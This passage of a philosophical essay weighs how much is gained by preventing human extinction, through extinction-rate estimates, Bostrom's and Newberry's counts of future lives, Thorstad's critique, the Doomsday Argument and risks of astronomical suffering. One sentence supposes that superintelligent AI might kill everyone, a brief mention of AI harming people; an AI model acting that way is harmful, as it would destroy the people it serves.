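If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth adds only five-ninths of the value of the present century. Cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45 times the value of the present century, raising the total value of the future from 4 times that value to 49 times. Even then, humanity's life expectancy would be only about 5,000 years, and Thorstad thinks feasible space settlements would do little against the main dangers.

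### A calculation that leaves out the distant future

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated whether it would be worth paying to prevent an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity. To do this, he had to estimate how many years of life would be lost to extinction. He notes that humanity might survive for trillions of years, but assumes 1.6 million years, about as long as the earlier human species *Homo erectus* survived, and a population of 10 billion, which gives 16 quadrillion years of life.

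A life expectancy of 1.6 million years corresponds to a constant extinction rate of 1 in 1.6 million a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting a billion years is e^(−625), so the time limit set by the Sun has almost no effect on the expected total of future welfare.

The low figure of 1.6 million years suited Matheny's purpose, because if asteroid defence is worth its cost with that much time at stake, it is also worth its cost with more. But he did not show that a longer future adds nothing to the expected total. With the same population, a trillion years would contain 625,000 times as much life as he counted, so even a 1 in 625,000 chance of lasting that long would add as much as his figure. Someone who leaves this possibility out has to be confident that its probability is much lower than that.

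### What the evidence says about the rate

The best-known figure for the risk of extinction comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. The Stern Review discounted future welfare by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that humanity would die out. This rate was an assumption for an economic model and was not derived from data on extinctions. It implies that humanity has about a 1 in 10 chance of dying out within a century and only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

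Ng (2010), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, called this rate "VERY excessive" and argued that it should be at least ten times lower. His evidence was that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about half a million years and that vertebrate species last 2 to 4 million years on average. Species that live in many places and eat many things, as people do, usually last longer than specialists. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, our survival so far would have been extremely unlikely.

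Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this kind of reasoning to calculate a limit on the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and dangers that nobody has yet identified. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, a cautious estimate of our species' age, is e^(−200,000μ). That chance is 10 per cent at a rate of 1 in 87,000 and about one in a million at 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the calculation instead uses the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000.

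Survivorship bias could distort these upper bounds on the extinction rate. Only a species that has survived can study its past, and if science takes a long time to develop, any species that estimates its extinction rate will have a long history, however dangerous that history was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in four ways. In the simplest model, scientific observers arise by chance and could do so at any time, and the bias changes the upper bounds by less than a factor of two. This is because, if the extinction rate had been very high, the few species to produce scientists would have done so unusually early, and would therefore have a short past. The record becomes useless only if observers need a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

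The table puts these figures on the same scale, with Ord's estimate of the total existential risk.

| Source | Yearly rate | Life expectancy at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes, 1 in 6 this century | 0.18% | 550 years |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| Ng | 0.01% or less | 10,000 years or more |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, natural causes, from our species | probably below 0.0011% | over 87,000 years |
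| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, natural causes, from our genus | probably below 0.00011% | over 870,000 years |

Every figure in the last column is at least a thousand times shorter than the Earth's remaining billion years. However, the figures in the bottom two rows are lower bounds, because a survival record only puts an upper limit on the extinction rate. A natural rate of 1 in a billion fits the past 2 million years just as well as a rate of 1 in 100 million. The argument that the gain is negligible therefore depends on dangers that people create.

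History is a poor guide to risks that earlier people never faced. Ord puts the natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000 and the total at 1 in 6, so on his figures these new risks make up more than 99.9 per cent of the danger. His figures are judgements, and the total overstates the risk of extinction because it includes disasters that some people would survive. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the varied places where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. But it also predicts that new technology will make more destructive weapons possible.

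### What follows from not knowing the rate

Ng assumed a constant extinction rate, giving ignorance as his reason. But someone who does not know which of several rates is right should calculate the expected total welfare under each and average the totals. The low rates contribute most of that average because humanity lasts so much longer under them.

Suppose two yearly rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, are equally likely. Humanity's life expectancy is 1,000 years at the higher rate and a million years at the lower, so the average is

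(1,000 + 1,000,000)/2 = 500,500 years

Averaging the two rates before calculating life expectancy would give a rate of about 1 in 2,000 a year and a life expectancy of 2,000 years, which is 250 times too low. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is 0.0045 per cent under the higher rate and 99 per cent under the lower one. If people are still here in 10,000 years, they can therefore be almost sure that the lower rate was the true one. The rate people should expect falls over time, even though neither candidate rate changes.

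*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay written in reply to Thorstad, applies the same reasoning to the dispute between Stern and Ng. If Stern's annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent and Ng's of 0.01 per cent are equally credible, humanity's average life expectancy is 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of 0.018 per cent would give the same life expectancy, and this is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

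The essay also gives two reasons why the extinction rate might fall over time. Asteroids and nuclear weapons threaten people for as long as they exist, but a new technology may be dangerous mainly when it arrives. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone, for example, but the danger may not persist if people survive its arrival. Other suspected dangers may turn out to be impossible. Treating temporary or impossible dangers as yearly risks that continue for ever exaggerates the chance of extinction.

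If the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, the chance of lasting a billion years is effectively zero, so the limit set by the Sun makes almost no difference. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that the risk is 1 in a billion, with the other 99 per cent split equally between the two higher risks, humanity's life expectancy is 6.8 million years with a limit of a billion years and 10.5 million without one. Removing the limit therefore raises the expected total by more than half, and nearly all of both figures comes from the 1 per cent chance of the lowest risk. The gain would be below 1 per cent only if the probability of that risk were less than about 1 in 70,000.

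Thorstad reasonably argues that such low rates are unlikely. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. A rate of 1 in a billion would also have to hold for hundreds of millions of years, which would require permanent control of every serious danger, including those nobody has thought of yet. These points justify giving the very low rate a small probability, but it is hard to see how they could justify one as small as 1 in 70,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests, only as a personal judgement, a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

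Ng has since moved close to the time-of-perils curve that he declined to adopt in 1991. In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, Ng (2018) still puts the extinction rate below 0.01 per cent a year, but he now treats the next century or two as the critical period. He thinks that if people act responsibly during that time, they can keep the rate small afterwards, especially once they have settled in space.

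## The view that the gain is enormous because a long future outweighs its low odds

If people settled the Solar System or the galaxy, trillions of times as many people could live as are likely to live on Earth alone. Even a remote chance of that outcome could make up nearly all of the expected total, because one very large possibility can dominate an average.

Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) illustrates this with a future of 10 billion lives per century for a million years, which comes to 10^14 lives (100 trillion). A 50 per cent chance that nobody else will ever be born only halves the expected number. But a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years, which would be 10^18 lives, raises the expected number to about 10^16, or 100 times the original figure.

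Anyone who wants to ignore settlement therefore needs to be almost certain that it won't happen. Greaves and MacAskill think nobody can justify that much confidence, since there is no known scientific obstacle to settling space. They ask readers whether they would be as surprised to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems as they would be to win the lottery.

The expected number of future lives can be large even without space settlement. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper starts with people who never leave the Earth. If they have a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, at 10 billion lives per century, that chance alone contributes 10^14 lives to the expected total. The relevant question is how much settlement would add to that.

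### Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live

The philosopher Nick Bostrom produced the best-known figures. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he considered digital people living around the 10^13 or so stars of the local supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that computers powered by one star could carry out 10^42 operations a second and that a human mind needs about 10^17. The supercluster could then support

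10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

minds at once, or about 10^38 lives per century.

In 2013 he gave a deliberately cautious estimate for people who stay on Earth. If Earth held a billion people at a time for a billion years, that would be 10^18 years of life in total, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* estimates how many people could live in the galaxies that very fast spacecraft could reach, which contain roughly 10^20 stars. If a tenth of those stars have a habitable planet, and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, the total is 10^35 lives of a century each. The book also estimates that the same stars could power at least 10^85 computer operations before they burn out. Simulating one human mind for a century takes about 10^27 operations, so there could be 10^58 digital lives.

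As Newberry points out, these figures show how many people could exist, which is different from how many to expect.

### Newberry's estimate step by step

Newberry estimated the expected number of future lives. For each region that people might settle, he multiplied how long they would last by how many lives the region could support per century.

He assumed that humanity would last 1 million years on Earth, based on the fossil record and the frequency of natural disasters. He argued that this is cautious even allowing for dangers that people create, because those dangers could at worst cut the million years to nothing, while success in controlling them could add hundreds of millions. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion in 2100, and 11 billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries is 1.1 × 10^14 lives.

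For the Solar System, he assumed a duration between 1 million and 5 billion years, the upper limit being roughly when the Sun will leave its present stage. Treating every duration in that range as equally likely gives an average of 2.5 billion years. The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so he multiplied 11 billion lives per century by 2 billion to get about 2 × 10^19. Over 25 million centuries, that comes to 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounded to 10^27.

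For the Milky Way, he put the upper limit at 10 trillion years, which gives an average of 5 trillion. He then halved this to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state and destroys everything in its path. His figure for digital people assumes they get 1 per cent of the available sunlight or starlight and each use about as much power as a human brain, 12 to 20 watts.

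| Region | Average duration | Biological lives per century | Future biological lives | Future digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 2.5 billion years | 10^19 | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 2.5 trillion years | 10^25 | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All reachable galaxies | 2.5 trillion years | 10^35 | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Some of these figures do not follow from Newberry's stated method, which was to multiply the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the Milky Way, at least 100 billion. That gives about 10^30 lives per century, 100,000 times the 10^25 he reports, and a Milky Way total of over 10^40. The apparent slip makes his estimate too low, so it does not weaken the argument, but Greaves and MacAskill reprinted the figure.

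Newberry weights the regions by probability and gets an expected total on the order of 10^30 lives. Greaves and MacAskill use his table but choose lower totals. Their main estimate is at least 10^24, although a 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way would by itself add 10^32. Their low estimate of 10^18 corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System and no chance of anything larger. A third estimate, 10^14, excludes both settlement and digital people.

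Newberry also gives a total for what he calls an extremely conservative reader. This reader gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and expects digital people to receive a trillionth of humanity's resources. Newberry reports 10^28 lives, but his printed inputs give about 10^23. The Solar System contributes 10^27 × 10^−4 = 10^23 lives, and digital people, who in his model use resources a billion times more efficiently, add only a thousandth of that.

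He does not explain the difference. The total would be 10^28 if digital people received a ten-thousandth of the resources instead of a trillionth, so a mistyped input may be the cause. Even the lower figure is a billion times the 10^14 lives he expects on Earth.

### Most of the gain comes from more people at once

Moving from Newberry's Earth to his Solar System multiplies the number of lives by about 4.5 trillion, which breaks down into

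- 2.5 billion years / 1 million years = 2,500 times as long
- 20 quintillion people / 11 billion people = 1.8 billion times as many at once.

If humanity lasted 2.5 billion years but never exceeded 11 billion people, there would be about 3 × 10^17 lives. If a population of 20 quintillion lasted only a million years, there would be 2 × 10^23. The larger population therefore matters far more than the longer duration, even if humanity died out long before the Sun did.

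People would still have to get there in time. Suppose that the extinction rate is constant and that the population jumps from 11 billion to 20 quintillion after t years. The jump doubles the expected total if the chance of surviving until then is 1 in 1.8 billion, which happens when

t = ln(1.8 billion)/r = 21.3/r.

At Ng's extinction risk of 0.01 per cent a year, settlement doubles the expected total if people fill the Solar System within about 213,000 years. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, they would have to fill it within about 9,500 years. Growing from 8 billion people to 20 quintillion takes about 2,200 years at 1 per cent a year, which is soon enough at either level of risk. At 0.1 per cent a year it takes nearly 22,000 years, which is soon enough only at Ng's.

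The duration figure is much harder to defend. If all durations from 1 million to 5 billion years are equally likely, a civilisation that settles the Solar System has an 80 per cent chance of lasting more than a billion years and less than a 0.2 per cent chance of dying out within 10 million. An average of 2.5 billion years corresponds to a constant extinction rate of about 4 in 10 billion a year, or 3 in 10 billion if the Sun cuts off the longest futures. That is about 250,000 times lower than Ng's rate.

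Newberry is so optimistic because nearly all known natural catastrophes affect only one planet, but this reason doesn't apply to dangers that people create and might take with them.

Changing the assumed probabilities has a small effect compared with a factor of 4.5 trillion. If each tenfold range of durations were equally likely, so that 10 to 100 million years had the same chance as 100 million to a billion, the average would be about 590 million years, roughly a quarter of Newberry's. A 99 per cent chance of early extinction would lower the average by a factor of 100.

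### Whether 20 quintillion people would fit

Newberry assumes energy limits the population of the Solar System, but by his figures each person would have about 19 million watts of sunlight, thousands of times what the average person uses now. People would run out of room and building material long before they ran out of power.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) cites a design for rotating cylinders, 461 kilometres in radius, that people would live inside. Using all the carbon in the asteroid belt to build them would provide about 50 times the Earth's land area. Twenty quintillion people would live there at a density of 2,700 per square metre of land, or five per square metre of floor if they lived in buildings 500 storeys high. Their bodies would weigh about half as much as the asteroid belt.

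Settlers could get much more material by taking apart moons or planets, since the belt has less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass. But that is a far larger project than building habitats, and Newberry's estimate needs it or something like it. If people filled only the 50 Earths' worth of land, at the density he assumes for the Earth, the population would be 50 times as large as on Earth and not 1.8 billion times. The gain would then be

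50 × 2,500 = 125,000 times,

and most of it would come from lasting longer. The Solar System would hold about 1.4 × 10^19 lives, far fewer than 10^27 but still far more than 10^14. Digital people would need much less space and material, so for them energy is a more plausible limit.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these are far too high. He accepts the total view and the use of expected values. His criticisms are of the arithmetic, and concern cumulative risk, background risk and population dynamics.

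Bostrom claimed in 2013 that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because 10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8. Thorstad replies that this is true only if the reduction is in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over the whole billion years, and that achieving this is much harder than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting 10 million centuries, the risk must average about 2 in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, about 100,000 times higher. Most of the reduction would also have to come from later generations, whom we can't control.

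Background risk is the danger that remains after people have dealt with one threat. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that a $250 billion programme against biological threats would save a year of life for between $31 and $1,600, on one of their models, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the total extinction risk is 20 per cent a century, Thorstad calculates, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000, because something else would probably kill the people whom the programme had saved. Removing one part of the risk is therefore worth less when the overall risk is higher, contrary to a common intuition.

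He then applies constant background risks to the estimates of future lives:

| Region | Original estimate | 20% risk per century | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

Background risk greatly reduces every estimate, but the Solar System still has a billion times as many lives as the Earth in each of the last three columns. The risk doesn't reduce the proportional gain from settlement, partly because Thorstad generously assumes that each region is full from the start. With a 20 per cent risk per century, the chance of surviving the roughly 10,000 years that slow settlers might need is only about 1 in 5 billion.

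I think the criticism about population dynamics is the most damaging to the estimates for biological people. Thorstad points out that carrying capacity is a poor guide to population, because people have stopped having as many children as they can support. Global fertility has fallen from more than 5 births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Demographers mostly expect the population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline. Geruso and Spears, two economists Thorstad cites, calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens.

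Thorstad considers two reasons why the decline might reverse. Groups that have many children could become a larger share of the population, but their fertility is also falling, and children often do not copy their parents' family size. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far.

He allows that digital people could be different, because their creators could program them to value expansion. Their population might therefore come much closer to the number that its energy supply could support.

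### Replies to Thorstad

Mathers (2025) asked for an answer to these points in May 2025, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gave one that December in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that the estimates are so large that Thorstad's corrections would have to lower them by many more orders of magnitude (powers of ten) to matter.

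On cumulative and background risk, Bentham's Bulldog argues that there is a real chance of reaching a state in which extinction risk is almost zero. If there is a 10 per cent chance that such a state is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity would survive long enough to reach it, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10^30 lives. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign superintelligent AI might bring about such a state by suppressing the other dangers.

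Bentham's Bulldog gives a similar reply about population. The blogger doubts that people will use space to create as many happy minds as possible, but thinks that a 1 per cent chance of it would only divide the expected total by another 100. The blogger also argues that even a space civilisation certain to destroy itself after 10,000 years could contain an enormous amount of welfare.

This answers Thorstad if the aim is to estimate an expected total. Suppose Geruso and Spears are right that only 30 billion more people will be born on Earth. A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System for a single century would add 20 billion lives to the expected number, two-thirds as many as on Earth. Settlement is negligible only if its probability falls roughly as fast as the number of lives it would add rises, and Thorstad gives no reason to think that it does.

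But Bostrom's original claim seemed to follow from the size of the universe and simple multiplication. With this reply, it depends on guesses about the odds that near-perfect safety is possible and that people would want to expand, and nobody has good evidence for either.

Combining four conditions shows how much the guesses matter. Suppose people will fill the Solar System only if the engineering is possible, they survive until they can do it, they then keep the risk very low, and they want to fill the space. If each condition has a 1 per cent chance given the ones before it, the combined chance is 1 in 100 million.

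| Lives if people fill the Solar System | Expected lives at 1 in 100 million | Compared with 10^14 on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Newberry's energy limit) | 5 × 10^18 | about 50,000 times as many |
| 1.4 × 10^19 (habitats from the asteroid belt) | 1.4 × 10^11 | about 0.1% as many |

At the same odds, settlement accounts for most of the expected total with the larger population and adds almost nothing with the smaller one. The number of people who could live in space at once therefore matters as much as the probability that anyone goes there. The larger population would be easier to reach with digital people, so much of the case for an enormous gain depends on whether computers could support minds with welfare.

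### The Doomsday Argument

According to the Doomsday Argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated, probability alone makes a vast future very unlikely. If we list everyone who will ever live in order of birth, 90 per cent of them will be in the last 90 per cent of the list, so it would be surprising to find ourselves very near the beginning. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so if there will be 10^27 people in all, we are in the first ten-thousandth of a trillionth of the list.

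The argument greatly reduces the expected total. Suppose that before considering our place in the list, we think there is a 99 per cent chance that 200 billion people will ever live and a 1 per cent chance that 10^27 will. The expected total is then 10^25. The argument assumes that we are equally likely to be anyone on the list, so the chance of having our particular place is 1 in 200 billion in the small future and 1 in 10^27 in the large one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, therefore cuts the probability of the large future from 1 per cent to about 2 in 10^18. The large future now adds only 2 billion people to the expected total, which falls to 202 billion.

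This fall in probability would defeat the view that the gain is enormous. A future with a thousand times as many people is a thousand times less likely, so it adds no more to the expected total than the smaller future does.

Newberry offers three replies, and I think only one is strong. He notes that the argument only sets a starting probability and that other evidence also counts. That is true, but in this example the other evidence would have to favour the large future by a factor of about 5 × 10^15 to cancel the effect.

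He also notes that the argument, on its own, implies an infinite expected number of people. If we know nothing else about the total, the chance that it exceeds x is 100 billion divided by x, so there is a 50 per cent chance of more than 200 billion people and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10 trillion. Each tenfold range of totals is a tenth as likely as the one below it but contains totals ten times as large, so every range adds the same amount to the average. With no upper limit, the average is infinite.

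However, matter and energy limit how many people could ever live. Under this rule, the expected total is about 800 billion if that limit is 10^14, Newberry's figure for Earth, and 3.8 trillion if it is 10^27, his figure for the Solar System. Raising the limit from Earth's to the Solar System's would therefore make the expected total only about five times as large, although the limit itself is ten trillion times higher.

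The strong reply is that our evidence includes the fact that we exist, as well as our place in the list. A world with more people gives each possible person more chances to exist, so under the Self-Indication Assumption we should favour larger populations in proportion to their size. A future with a thousand times as many people then gets a thousandfold boost, which exactly cancels the thousandfold penalty from the Doomsday Argument. This restores the original probabilities and the expected total of 10^25.

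Philosophers disagree about whether to accept the Self-Indication Assumption. It implies that anyone choosing between two theories of the universe should strongly favour the one with more people, however weak the other evidence for it is. Those who reject it need another answer to the Doomsday Argument, and one option is to question who belongs on the list of people it counts. It is unclear whether to include early human species or digital people, and the choice changes how surprising our position on the list is.

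## The view that the total could fall because many added lives might be bad

Estimates of 10^27 or more future lives imply a large total of welfare only if those lives are good on average. If the average future life held more suffering than happiness, settling more worlds would lower the total.

Suppose there is a 55 per cent chance that average welfare turns out to be +1 unit per person per year, and a 45 per cent chance that it turns out to be −1. The expected average is

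0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) = +0.1

With 10 billion people on Earth, the expected total is 1 billion units a year, and settling enough worlds for a trillion people raises it to 100 billion. But nobody can forecast life a million years from now to within ten points. If the odds shift by that much, to 45 per cent good and 55 per cent bad, the expected average becomes −0.1, and the same settlement lowers the expected total from −1 billion to −100 billion.

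### How settlers could spread suffering

A suffering risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. The essayist Brian Tomasik describes several in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), and estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduced.

Tomasik deliberately leaves out happiness, so the 70 per cent is a probability that suffering would increase, not that total welfare would fall. A galaxy with a thousand happy people for every miserable one would contain more suffering than the Earth does, but also far more welfare. Gottlieb points out in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023) that settlement would increase suffering almost automatically, since nearly every life contains some.

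Tomasik's reasons for expecting a great deal of suffering matter more than the figure. Settlers might fill other planets with wild animals, most of which die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution, and military planners might simulate battles, in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. Future computers might also run huge numbers of what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines, small learning programs that go through something like pain.

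A civilisation that used most of the Sun's output to run minds could have billions of times as many minds as the Earth has now. Total suffering would then rise unless each unit of energy caused billions of times less suffering than it does now.

Settlement could also relieve suffering if people found wild animals in pain on other planets and helped them, which the philosopher David Pearce calls a cosmic rescue mission. But nobody has found such animals, alien life may be mostly bacteria, and Tomasik expects that people would create many more suffering minds than they rescued.

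In a 2018 paper that Gottlieb quotes, Torres expects the suffering to come from conflict. Settlers on distant worlds would develop different bodies, values and languages until they could no longer trust one another, and no government could police them all.

Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, scores arguments on both sides for strength. When the scores are added up by different methods, the result is highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent and almost never highly positive. The scores are one person's judgements, and Anthis warns that the arguments overlap, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice.

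Evidence supports two of the pessimistic points. Americans' reported happiness has changed little since 1972, although the country has grown much richer, so wealth may not raise average welfare much. The progress of recent centuries has mostly helped people, who can demand better treatment, but Anthis expects many future minds to be small, strange and powerless, more like farmed animals than citizens.

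### Bad futures might expand more than good ones

The first example assumed that good and bad futures would expand equally. If bad ones expand more, settlement can lower the expected total even when a good future is more likely. Keep the 55 per cent chance of a good future, but suppose that a kind civilisation would settle 100 worlds and a cruel one 130:

0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 130 = −3.5

The sign changes once the cruel civilisation settles more than 1.22 times as many worlds as the kind one.

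*Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb 2022) gives a reason to expect this pattern. A colony able to survive a disaster on Earth would need about a million people, and setting up enough food production for them would take at least a century. The people who paid for it would be helping strangers born long after they died. In one telephone survey, respondents would give up 45 lives a century from now to save one today. Voters who think like this will not pay for a colony, and politicians who face an election every few years will not force them to. NASA's share of US federal spending fell from 4.4 per cent in 1966, during the race to the Moon, to 0.5 per cent in 2018.

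Settlement is therefore most likely where this reluctance disappears. It might disappear if an asteroid were three years away, but people in such a hurry would make irreversible mistakes. It might also disappear under a totalitarian government that wanted to rule for ever, because such a government would care about the distant future and could force its subjects to pay for settlement.

The survey evidence is weaker than that one result suggests, because a differently worded question produced a rate of about three future lives for one present life. Gottlieb also considers only states whose citizens have some control over spending. A rich founder or a company might settle another world for private reasons, though Gottlieb doubts that any known space business, such as asteroid mining, needs permanent towns. A badly built refuge would be hard on its first settlers, but their descendants could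 improve it. The totalitarian case is more serious for the long-run average, because a government designed to last might never allow such improvements.

### What future people would want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply to the pessimists in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Future people will have powerful technology, so the quality of life will depend largely on what they want. They might want what we would want after careful reflection, or they might care about things that we think neither good nor bad. They are very unlikely to want what we think terrible, because few of the countless possible aims are the precise opposite of ours. Most people who care what happens to strangers wish them well, although sadists exist.

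Indifference could still do great harm. Factory farming came about because people wanted cheap meat, and hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that deliberate kindness could outweigh such side effects, because a mind designed to be happy should produce far more welfare from the same resources than a mind designed for work loses through neglect. Suppose that 99 per cent of resources go to neglected working minds with a welfare of −1 per unit of resources, and 1 per cent to minds designed for happiness, with a welfare of +1,000. The total is then

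0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 1,000 = +9

They conclude that colonising space has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

This reply has several weak points. The result depends on how much more of the resources go to kind aims than to cruel ones. In the same example, if a sadistic group used a further 1 per cent of resources to make minds as miserable as the others are happy, the total would fall back below zero. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate whether future people would relieve more suffering in space than they caused, they assume that altruistic aims get 40 times the resources of opposed ones. With a ratio of 10 and everything else unchanged, the estimate is that future people would cause more suffering than they relieved.

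People with good intentions may also overlook some of the minds that need their concern. Someone who correctly predicted in 1921 that people would become more humane could easily have missed the growth of factory farming. Digital people may seem even stranger to us than chickens do, and so get less sympathy. Besides, a civilisation that spreads through space will probably consist of people who value growth and new life, since those who don't will leave fewer descendants. Such people may be too quick to judge that a life is worth living.

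Finally, happiness may be harder to produce than misery. Many people think a good life needs freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else, while severe pain is enough to make a life bad. If so, a future with only some of these goods might contain plenty of suffering and little of real value. This objection is weaker for anyone who thinks pleasure alone makes a life good, because pleasure could be as simple to produce as pain.

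Our descendants could in principle stop expanding into space if they found it did harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds little value, because people wise enough to stop would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway, while cruel or indifferent rulers would carry on. In their model, if the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, the option to stop adds only 0.07.

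Space might not stay empty without us. Tomasik supposes that colonisation by an average alien species would cause 1 unit of suffering and colonisation by compassionate humans 0.5. If there is an even chance that compassionate people lose control of colonisation, and the result is then as bad as with aliens, human colonisation would cause 0.75 units on average. It would reduce suffering only if the chance of aliens otherwise filling the same space were above 75 per cent, which Tomasik finds hard to believe. The possibility of alien colonisation affects the total for all minds but not total human welfare.

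### How much weight suffering should get

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to compare suffering with happiness. Gottlieb borrows a test from Althaus, in which you say how large x must be before you would create a world where x people live in a utopia and another 100 suffer extremely. Your answer shows how much weight you give to suffering. Someone who says 400 gives it about four times as much weight as happiness.

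In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates the right weight at roughly 4 to 10. The table applies different weights to the example with a 55 per cent chance of a good future.

| Weight on suffering | Expected average welfare | Chance of a good future needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.35 | 67% |
| 4 | −1.25 | 80% |
| 10 | −3.95 | 91% |

Even a weight of 2 makes expansion look bad here, because the example gives a wholly miserable future almost the same chance as a wholly happy one. Most futures would probably be mixed. If 95 per cent of people were happy and 5 per cent were as miserable as the others were happy, the weighted average would still be +0.45 with a weight of 10 on misery. MacAskill expects missed chances to create happiness to be more common than the creation of suffering, so the higher weight does not make him a pessimist.

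Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. On that view, even a mostly happy galaxy would be a disaster if it contained enough torture. Those who think happiness and suffering simply add up have to accept a different uncomfortable result. A world with any number of tortured people can be better than a smaller world where everyone flourishes, provided that the larger world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Settling space could make populations that large possible.

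### Which minds count

For humans alone, the evidence favours positive average welfare. In surveys, most people say they are fairly content, and they report more good feelings than bad ones from day to day. Suicide accounts for only 1.7 per cent of deaths in the United States, though fear, taboo and concern for family keep many unhappy people alive.

Settlement could lower average human welfare and still raise the total. Gottlieb discusses an imagined future where 10 billion people live on Earth much as they do now. Another 2 billion on Venus have chronic lung disease because an attempt to make the planet habitable failed, and half a million on Mars are even sicker. If the lives on Venus and Mars are still worth living, they add to the total. Someone who cares only about the average would consider the settlement a loss.

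Animals fall outside a total of human welfare, but anyone deciding whether to settle space for the sake of welfare has to consider them. There are now three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every person, and most farmed animals live in conditions that probably make their lives bad. Settlers might stop farming animals. Gottlieb argues that raising livestock in a space colony would be impractical, which would give people a strong reason to perfect meat grown from cells. But meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years, and settlers on an Earth-like planet would have room for farms.

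Wild animals are far more numerous. For every person there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders, and most small animals live very briefly. Nobody knows whether insects feel anything, so the result depends on how much each one counts. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a small insect perhaps 100,000. Imagine a settled planet with 100,000 such insects per person, a thousand times fewer than the lowest estimate for Earth:

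- If a creature's welfare counts in proportion to its neurons, all the insects together count as much as about a ninth of a person.
- If it counts in proportion to the square root of its neurons, they count as much as 108 people.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz found the same sensitivity in a model of present-day life spreading through space. The total was positive when they weighted creatures by neuron count and negative when they weighted them by its square root. Settlers living in sealed habitats with few animals would largely avoid the problem.

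Digital people would probably affect the total most. On Newberry's figures, they would outnumber biological people in the Solar System by a thousand to one. If every biological person had a welfare of +1, an average of −0.001 among digital people would bring the total to zero, and an average of +0.001 would double it. Evolution shaped the balance of pain and pleasure in animals, but designers could choose a different balance for digital people. Their welfare is therefore harder to predict, and both great happiness and great misery are more possible.

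### A better future or a longer one

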